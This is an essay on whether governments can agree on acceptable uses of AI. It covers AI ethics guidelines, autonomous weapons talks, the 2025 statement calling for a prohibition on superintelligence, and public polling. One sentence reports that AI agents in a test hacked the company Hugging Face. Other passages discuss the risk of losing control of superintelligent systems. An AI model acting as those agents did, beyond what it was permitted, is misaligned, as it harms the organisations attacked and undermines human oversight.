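Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, and very few have followed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) finds no state openly violating the treaty. States that wanted to test had a reason not to sign, so this record does not prove that signing restrained the others. The established nuclear powers also had decades of test data and could use computer simulations. Still, the expectation that nobody tests has made it politically harder to start again.

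It has come under strain recently. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied any plan to resume explosions, and by September 2026 the United States had not resumed them. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing and that both deny it.

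The unmet condition makes such accusations harder to resolve. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data as inconclusive. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but its short-notice inspections cannot begin until it is in force.

The treaty also requires consensus to lift part of its ban. China wanted to keep the option of using nuclear explosions for mining and construction. Iran suggested allowing one if four-fifths of the members agreed. According to the Acronym Institute, several delegations were interested because they assumed that four-fifths would never agree and that the proposal would let China sign without losing face. The final text is stricter. A review conference must first decide by consensus that such explosions may be permitted, and an amendment conference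 must then agree with no votes against. Most delegations were content with this because civilian explosions would remain illegal in practice. The first review conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, so China cannot make its request until a decade after all nine missing states, including China, have ratified.

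## Attempts by states to agree on acceptable uses of AI

Governments have readily agreed on general principles for AI but have struggled to agree on what those principles forbid. The test-ban negotiators, by contrast, knew what they wanted to forbid and argued about which states had to join. Governments have tried hardest to reach agreement on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed at the United Nations since 2014. In November 2026 they extended those talks until 2028.

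### Shared principles with different meanings

By the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined how far these agreed. They searched the web and followed references between documents until they found nothing new, then sorted the ethical content of 84 documents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

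| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Some of the things it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing code and data, or explaining a decision to the person affected |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Removing bias, sharing the benefits of AI, or a right to appeal |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Preventing accidents and misuse, or preventing discrimination |
| Responsibility | 60 | Legal liability, or professional integrity |
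| Privacy | 47 | A right in itself, or control over one's own data |

The reviewers found that the documents differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom it bound and how to apply it. For instance, some assigned responsibility to developers and others to institutions or the whole industry. They differed even on whether a machine could be accountable.

People can sign the same five principles and still disagree about whether police should use cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd. One critic might object that the software misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others. The supplier can fix that by collecting more photographs of those groups, but this takes away some of their control over their own data, a conflict between fairness and privacy that Jobin and colleagues noticed in the guidelines. Another critic might think the police should not identify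 passers-by at all, and would therefore consider more accurate software worse.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI ethics guidelines with medical ethics, which also rests on a few abstract principles. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a long record of past cases to guide them and professional bodies that can bar them from practice. AI developers have little of this, so they have no settled way to get from a principle to a decision. The principles are still useful, because a company that has promised transparency finds it harder to defend keeping a system secret, and critics can cite the promise.

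The guidelines also came from a narrow group of countries. More than a third were American or British, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. UNESCO's 193 members partly corrected this in November 2021 by adopting a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States was not a member at the time and rejoined in 2023.

Unlike most earlier guidelines, the text UNESCO's members adopted rejects particular uses of AI. It states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general conduct and treating them better or worse as a result. The text also states that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

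China joined in adopting this recommendation, although it runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. It could do so because the recommendation does not define mass surveillance or social scoring, and a government can always describe its cameras as crime prevention. Nobody has the power to rule that description false, and the recommendation is not binding anyway. The UN declaration on cloning had much the same weakness, since each government could decide which kinds of cloning offended human dignity.

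The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids police to use live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a listed serious crime. Officers normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. Shoplifting is not a listed crime, so an officer can tell from the law that using live face recognition to find a shoplifter is forbidden. The European Parliament passed the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it applies in the 27 member states.

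### What the public would have a car do

Governments might find it easier to agree if their citizens already did. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim et al., 2018), the largest study of public moral preferences about AI, used an online game in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Players chose whether the car stayed on course or swerved. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the victims were people or pets. The researchers compared millions of choices to estimate how much each attribute raised a character's chance of being spared.

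The game collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Players everywhere tended to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 players, the researchers found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for people over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which consisted mostly of Latin American countries.

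Players chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated. The game also gave them no option to treat the two groups equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option, and most people chose it when the groups differed in age, sex or status. A German government commission of experts had already decided in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age. So one of the study's three strongest preferences, for sparing the young, conflicts with the commission's rule and seems to result partly from how the game put the question.

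Later work used simpler dilemmas. In 2020 some of the same researchers reported on 70,000 people in 42 countries who judged versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. About 81% accepted diverting the trolley onto the one person, and about half accepted pushing someone in front of it. Nearly every country ranked the cases in the same order, though the share who accepted each act varied considerably. Bago and colleagues (2022), in a study of 45 countries, also found that using physical force made the killing seem worse in every region they compared.

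These results suggest that people across cultures share some moral intuitions. But the intuition that pushing is worse than diverting doesn't settle what the rule should be when half the respondents would permit pushing. The dilemmas also assume that the machine can predict exactly who will die, which a car can rarely do and a new general-purpose model can do even less often.

### Autonomous weapons: consensus needed to forbid

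JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), citing UN guidance, defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A soldier who launches one may not know whom or what it will hit. Autonomous weapons are a reasonable test of whether governments can agree on acceptable uses of AI, because the use is fairly specific, the stakes are plain and the talks began more than ten years ago.

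Talks on AI weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add protocols on particular weapons by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The history of chemical weapons has no such early agreement, though few armies gave up much by accepting the laser ban. As Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003.

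Experts met informally to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and members then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The group's 2023 mandate required it to work out the elements of an instrument by consensus but left open what kind of instrument, according to the text reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates.

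Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. These are the voting results in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

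The resolutions differed, so the figures don't track opinion on a single proposal. The first mainly requested a report on governments' views, while the last called on members of the weapons convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia voted against all four. In 2026 the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against. The American vote shifted with a change of administration. Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone could block an agreement, even though 163 states voted in favour of the resolution.

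The 163 states did not all back a treaty, since an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. Polls show wide public support, including a survey this autumn, cited by Løvold, in which 94% of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the survey, and respondents could favour control without specifying which AI weapons an army may keep.

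The two sides disagree about what kind of problem autonomous weapons pose. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects to letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies, and told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". American officials argued in earlier rounds that autonomous functions could make strikes more precise and spare civilians. Russia contends that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Field trials might settle whether a drone hits fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier does, but they could not resolve Hinds's objection to leaving the decision to an algorithm.

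States developing these weapons also don't want to give them up while their rivals keep them. Campaigners reply that cheap autonomous drones will not stay with the states that develop them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups and individuals can buy or build them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for states to ban autonomous weapons by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was the last real chance for states to at least start negotiations by that deadline.

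Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of talks about voluntary guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording after that. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also describes delegates spending hours of the last night on a few words.

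At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, someone suggested a "framework protocol", but no one seemed able to define the term. The majority then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and later dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

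The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draw up an instrument, and members will then decide whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both judgments are defensible. The group previously worked on elements of an instrument and now has a deadline for the instrument itself, but any member can still refuse the text in 2028 for the reasons it gave in 2026.

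Under the chemical weapons treaty's fallback vote, the proposal would have needed the support of two-thirds of members present and voting. If all 128 members had voted, it would have needed 86 votes, fewer than the 98 states on the campaigners' list. Some of those states may not belong to the convention or might not have voted yes, so the result is uncertain, but the proposal would have had a good chance.

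States need consensus to ban autonomous weapons, so development continues while they disagree. NPR's conclusion that the weapons will stay unregulated for at least two more years is too strong, because the laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians by any means, and no government at the conference denied this. However, no rule specifically covers autonomy. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts.

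Under this convention, governments could have banned the weapons until all 128 states agreed to allow them only by the same consensus that they failed to reach in Geneva. A reader who wants AI development to wait for consensus might still think the lack of such a ban was the mistake, because Austria alone could then have kept the ban in place, and Russia and the United States would have had to make concessions.

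Willing states could instead write a treaty elsewhere, and some observers told Reuters that they should prepare to. When the weapons convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a full ban separately and signed it in 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. More than a hundred states joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty that excluded the main producers might face the same pressure to leave, though the treaty could still stigmatize the weapons, as the landmine ban did.

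### Statements on AI in general, 2025 and 2026

Outside the weapons talks, governments have mostly issued statements. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from frontier AI but did not prohibit anything. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

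The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Washington apparently feared that the text would lead to too many rules, so a redraft to satisfy Britain could have made it harder for the United States to accept.

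The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 public figures launched in September 2025, sought to go beyond statements of this kind. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The red lines were meant to prevent what it called universally unacceptable risks, but it left governments to decide which risks those were. As examples, the campaign suggested bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on lethal autonomous weapons and on AI that passes itself off as human.

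The campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by a deadline, but development would continue whether or not they did, so developers would lose nothing if the deadline passed. By December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and the Geneva conference had just postponed the decision on one of the campaign's examples.

International AI governance reached the top of the UN's agenda in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) recounts the week's events in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute. On Monday 21 September, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", which generally means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The same day, President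 Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

Also on that Monday, Finland and Norway published a declaration on human control of AI. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed it, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Aguirre counts 22 countries, but the signatories include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission. The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access.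 They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did Britain. The sentence about human control is broad enough to cover nearly any arrangement. For example, a company would say that people are in control even if AI agents did most of the work on its next model while its engineers read a weekly summary.

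In November a smaller group met in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies that include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They announced "three fundamental areas of consensus": predictable regulation, quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and rigorous evaluation. They also promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive methods and results. Outsiders could check in a year whether the repository exists, while most of the other texts contain no promise that can be checked this way. None of the commitments concerns what people may use AI for, so the signatories could agree on how to test a model without first agreeing on its purposes.

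The American government chose a domestic arrangement, an accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump had told government agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so despite its name the accord does not set terms for building AI that outperforms all humans. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits could show that judgment to be too harsh if the auditors publish their findings.

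Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing would require very little moral agreement. Each government would only need to want to avoid mistaking the other's runaway system for an attack. The hotline could prevent a war, but it would not settle any questions about acceptable uses of AI.

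### Which texts could decide a dispute

One way to judge these agreements is to put a contested use to each and see whether the text gives an answer.

| Text | Contested use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | A city adds face recognition to all its street cameras to find criminals | Unclear, since "mass surveillance" has no definition |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Police use live face recognition to find a shoplifter | Forbidden |
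| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | A drone picks its own targets inside an area that a commander chose | Unclear, since a human remains responsible either way |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 2026 | AI agents build a new model while engineers read summaries | Unclear, since "control" has no measure |
| American and Chinese statement, 2024 | An AI system launches a nuclear weapon on its own decision | Ruled out |

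At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two rival governments agreed on who must make this one decision, but their statement is not a treaty, and it doesn't specify how far a president may rely on an AI system that recommends a launch and allows four minutes to respond.

Europe's rule is specific because its legislators argued over the exceptions for years, and a majority could then pass the result over the remaining objections. Courts will decide the cases that the legislators did not foresee. Members of the weapons convention cannot settle such cases by vote or in court, so they would have to resolve the hard ones in the text, with both Russia and the United States agreeing.

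On the evidence so far, the leading AI powers have agreed on a specific limit only where neither had much use for what it ruled out. Neither the United States nor China is known to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, so they gave up nothing they valued in the Lima statement. A limit on autonomous drones would take away something that several armies want and some may already be using.

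## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement would make agreement among scientists and among the public a precondition for building superintelligence. Developers would have to stop until both groups agreed, whereas governments let development continue while they talked in Geneva and Paris.

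### From six months to no end date

The institute had already made a simpler request in March 2023. Its open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, asked AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, more than 33,700 people signed. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter's further demands that the pause be "public and verifiable" and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

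Most of that request was measurable, since anyone can count six months and a company can compare a new model with GPT-4. The words "at least" left the end date open. The letter also asked developers to wait until people were confident that powerful systems would do good and pose manageable risks, without specifying which people. Still, a laboratory that wanted to comply could have planned to resume in late September 2023.

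The 2025 signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They wanted it "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the project also has "strong public buy-in". They gave no date and named no model.

The signatories have little in common beyond their support for the prohibition. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time it was published.

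### What the sentence leaves open

The statement's supporters disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, understood it as a call to pause work until scientists agree. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), Hunt asked Britain to lead an international moratorium and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that states can agree, though chemists kept working while that convention was negotiated. Hunt's reading of the statement is closer to its text, which would prohibit development as well as release.

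The statement and the press release also define superintelligence differently. The statement defines it as outperforming humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and the press release as outperforming them on "most". A system that was better than every mathematician, lawyer and programmer but could not remember last week's work might meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

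"Not lifted before" is stricter than "until", which most people use when they paraphrase the sentence. It makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient for lifting the prohibition. Even if scientists and the public both agreed, a government could keep the ban without contradicting the statement.

The first condition doesn't specify which scientists must agree. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that want to build superintelligence, and excluding them would remove much of the expertise. The words "will be done" also make agreement harder, because they refer to what developers will do. A scientist could accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would take the time to use it. The system must be controllable as well as safe, so one that treated people kindly but ignored their instructions would not meet the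 condition.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean support from Americans, from each country separately, or from humanity as a whole. The signatories did not set a percentage or appoint anyone to announce that either condition had been met.

The signatories also differ on whether anyone should ever meet the conditions. Bengio wants scientists to find designs "fundamentally incapable of harming people" so that the world can advance safely towards superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, considers it dangerous, immoral and completely unnecessary. They can all support the one-sentence statement because it leaves this question for later.

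### Whether anyone can show safety before building

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected within days that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark and defends the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball explained his objection at length in a debate with the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

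A law against superintelligence would have to define it, and Ball expects any definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagines a future model, "GPT-7", that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, writes better code than anyone and speeds up AI research, but has no tendency to seize power. He also argues that finding out whether a superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting, because speculation can't settle the question. A ban would therefore need an exception for approved researchers. They would then hold a monopoly, perhaps as a cartel of governments, and Ball considers such a monopoly dangerous in itself.

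If Ball is right, the first condition is nearly circular, because scientists would have to agree based on evidence that nobody may collect. Researchers can get some of this evidence by testing control methods on weaker systems, which the statement leaves legal, and checking whether the methods keep working as the systems improve. But some doubts will probably remain until somebody tests an actual superintelligence. Mowshowitz concedes that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe and wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it is acceptable.

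Tegmark answered that lawmakers need not define superintelligence and could regulate AI like medicines. A drug company must measure the benefits and harms of its product, and independent experts with no financial stake decide whether it may be sold. He said nuclear regulation is similar, since a company must show before building a reactor that it would have a meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI companies would have to show that a system will not overthrow the government or teach terrorists to make biological weapons, and more dangerous classes of system would face stricter tests. Translation software would pass easily. Tegmark thinks no company could yet meet the standard for superintelligence, and he would rather wait 20 years than get it wrong.

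Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Very few were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better evidence. Tegmark believes the drug left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs, but the true story supports his argument better, because it shows that putting the burden of proof on the maker prevented harm.

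But the company could in principle have satisfied Kelsey with data, without a consensus of the world's pharmacologists or the consent of the public. Drug companies also make a medicine and try it on volunteers before asking to sell it, whereas the statement forbids development. Tegmark's reactor example fits better, since reactors need permission before construction. But engineers can estimate the odds of a meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail, and no one has such figures for a superintelligence. Ball made a related point about aircraft regulators, who check, for instance, that the turbine blades meet a technical standard, but don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash.

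By the end, Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the US government. Ball's remark that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition itself seems fair. Ball was more open to a licence that depends on a numerical test, which is a measurable condition. If credible experts devised such a test, he expected companies to run it even without a law.

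### Whether the vagueness is a fault

Tegmark says the vagueness is deliberate. He points out that people demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that the demand gave legislators a reason to work out the details. Mowshowitz thinks the statement's purpose is to create common knowledge, meaning that people share a concern and know that others share it. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may stay quiet to avoid looking eccentric, but could speak more freely after a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs has signed.

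This is a good defence of a short statement. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Another difference is that campaigners against child labour did not propose to allow it again once experts and the public agreed. Legislators can define a prohibited activity when they write the law. To define "broad scientific consensus", they would have to choose a panel and a threshold, and those choices would largely decide whether the ban ever ended.

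Replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended the statement, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever", because his concern was the part about proving safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the organisers added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

Ball also worried about who would judge new models. He would not be particularly concerned if the US Supreme Court had to vote on whether each one was likely to take over the world, and he expected GPT-7 to pass 9–0. But a panel that included trade unions and other interest groups might reject the same model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark accepted that this could become very political. The signatories he had spoken to gave different reasons for signing: military figures feared losing control, populists on the left and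 right feared that workers would depend on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. A proof that superintelligence is controllable would satisfy only the military figures.

The host, Liron Shapira, attributed the whole disagreement to how likely Tegmark and Ball each think catastrophe is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation. Ball put it at 0.01%, a figure he later said he made up on the spot. Shapira expects they would propose similar policies if both estimated around 25%. That would certainly bring them closer, but Ball could still fear a government monopoly even if he raised his estimate a thousandfold.

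### What polls can measure

The organisers surveyed 2,000 American adults in the week before 5 October 2025 and published the results with the statement. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions and 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". Campaigners often repeat both figures.

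The 64% includes both people who want to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable and people who never want it. The press release did not mention the second group and reported that 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement. The difference matters for any condition for lifting the prohibition, because better evidence could persuade the first group but not the second. The institute did publish the split for "expert-level" AI, a less advanced category, where 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and 17% wanted it never developed. If someone proved it safe, up to 83% might accept it.

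Tegmark counted everyone outside the 5% when he claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence." About 31% of respondents were in neither the 64% nor the 5%, and some of them may have been undecided or content with regulated development.

Independent polls in 2026 also found wide support for caution. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, while 57% favoured immediate federal regulation. Oddly, more people wanted the pause than the regulation that would presumably provide the safeguards, though some may have been thinking of a data centre near their home. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

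Rethink Priorities, a research group, found slightly lower support in its own 2023 poll and attributed this partly to more neutral wording. Still, a difference of a few points would not turn an 86% majority into a minority. Americans favour more caution than their government has shown.

None of these polls measured buy-in to superintelligence, since nobody could yet offer respondents a system that scientists agreed was safe. According to the full survey report by the Future of Life Institute (2025), most respondents expected superhuman AI to be developed, but that isn't consent, since they presumably included many who didn't want it. Companies could also try to create the required public support. Kokotajlo recalls hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, because people might otherwise be angry and refuse to let the company build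 it. If a law made public support a condition, companies would spend money on advertising to win it.

Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and opinion varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A worldwide majority could therefore approve a system that most Americans rejected. If every country had to agree separately, the most worried country could block the system for all the others.

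### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose consulting a citizens' assembly rather than taking a poll, which records what people think before they have studied a question. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They published the essay on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to be improved more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him almost at once, but the race to develop AI continued.

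Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

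Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 4, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. Staying makes sense only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 40%. If there are ten hunters and each independently has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that the other nine all stay is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A careful hunter would leave, even though every companion is quite reliable.

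Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators with access to each laboratory can check whether it keeps to the agreed pace. But if the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, a rival government has little reason to believe the results. The assembly would act as a witness that all sides could trust.

A trustworthy witness to a shared slowdown is useful only if everyone involved prefers the slowdown to keeping a lead. But according to Austin, President Trump has warned AI companies that they could face criminal and regulatory action for slowing down.

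#### How an assembly would decide

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts and interested groups, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, and usually vote on recommendations. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* bases the legitimacy of such an assembly on its membership, which is far more representative than an elected body's.

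Ireland has used this method on a deep moral disagreement. In 2017, 64% of the members of its Citizens' Assembly voted to recommend allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66% of referendum voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Opponents had not changed their principles, but everyone knew from the official count what the public had decided. In a single country, "strong public buy-in" could mean something this definite.

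A global version would be much harder to organise. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already proposed one in a Fortune essay (Landemore, 2023), and Landemore's later *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out a plan in three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and within months the companies' models would turn the answers into a draft. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

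Development would continue during all three stages, and the result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that flout it damage their reputations. She also suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

#### Objections to its authority

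Landemore admits that a text based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This precedent is less reassuring for a decision that nobody could reverse. She also cites an investigation in which The Economist compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Using several models could expose some of the bias, but a few companies would still control them all.

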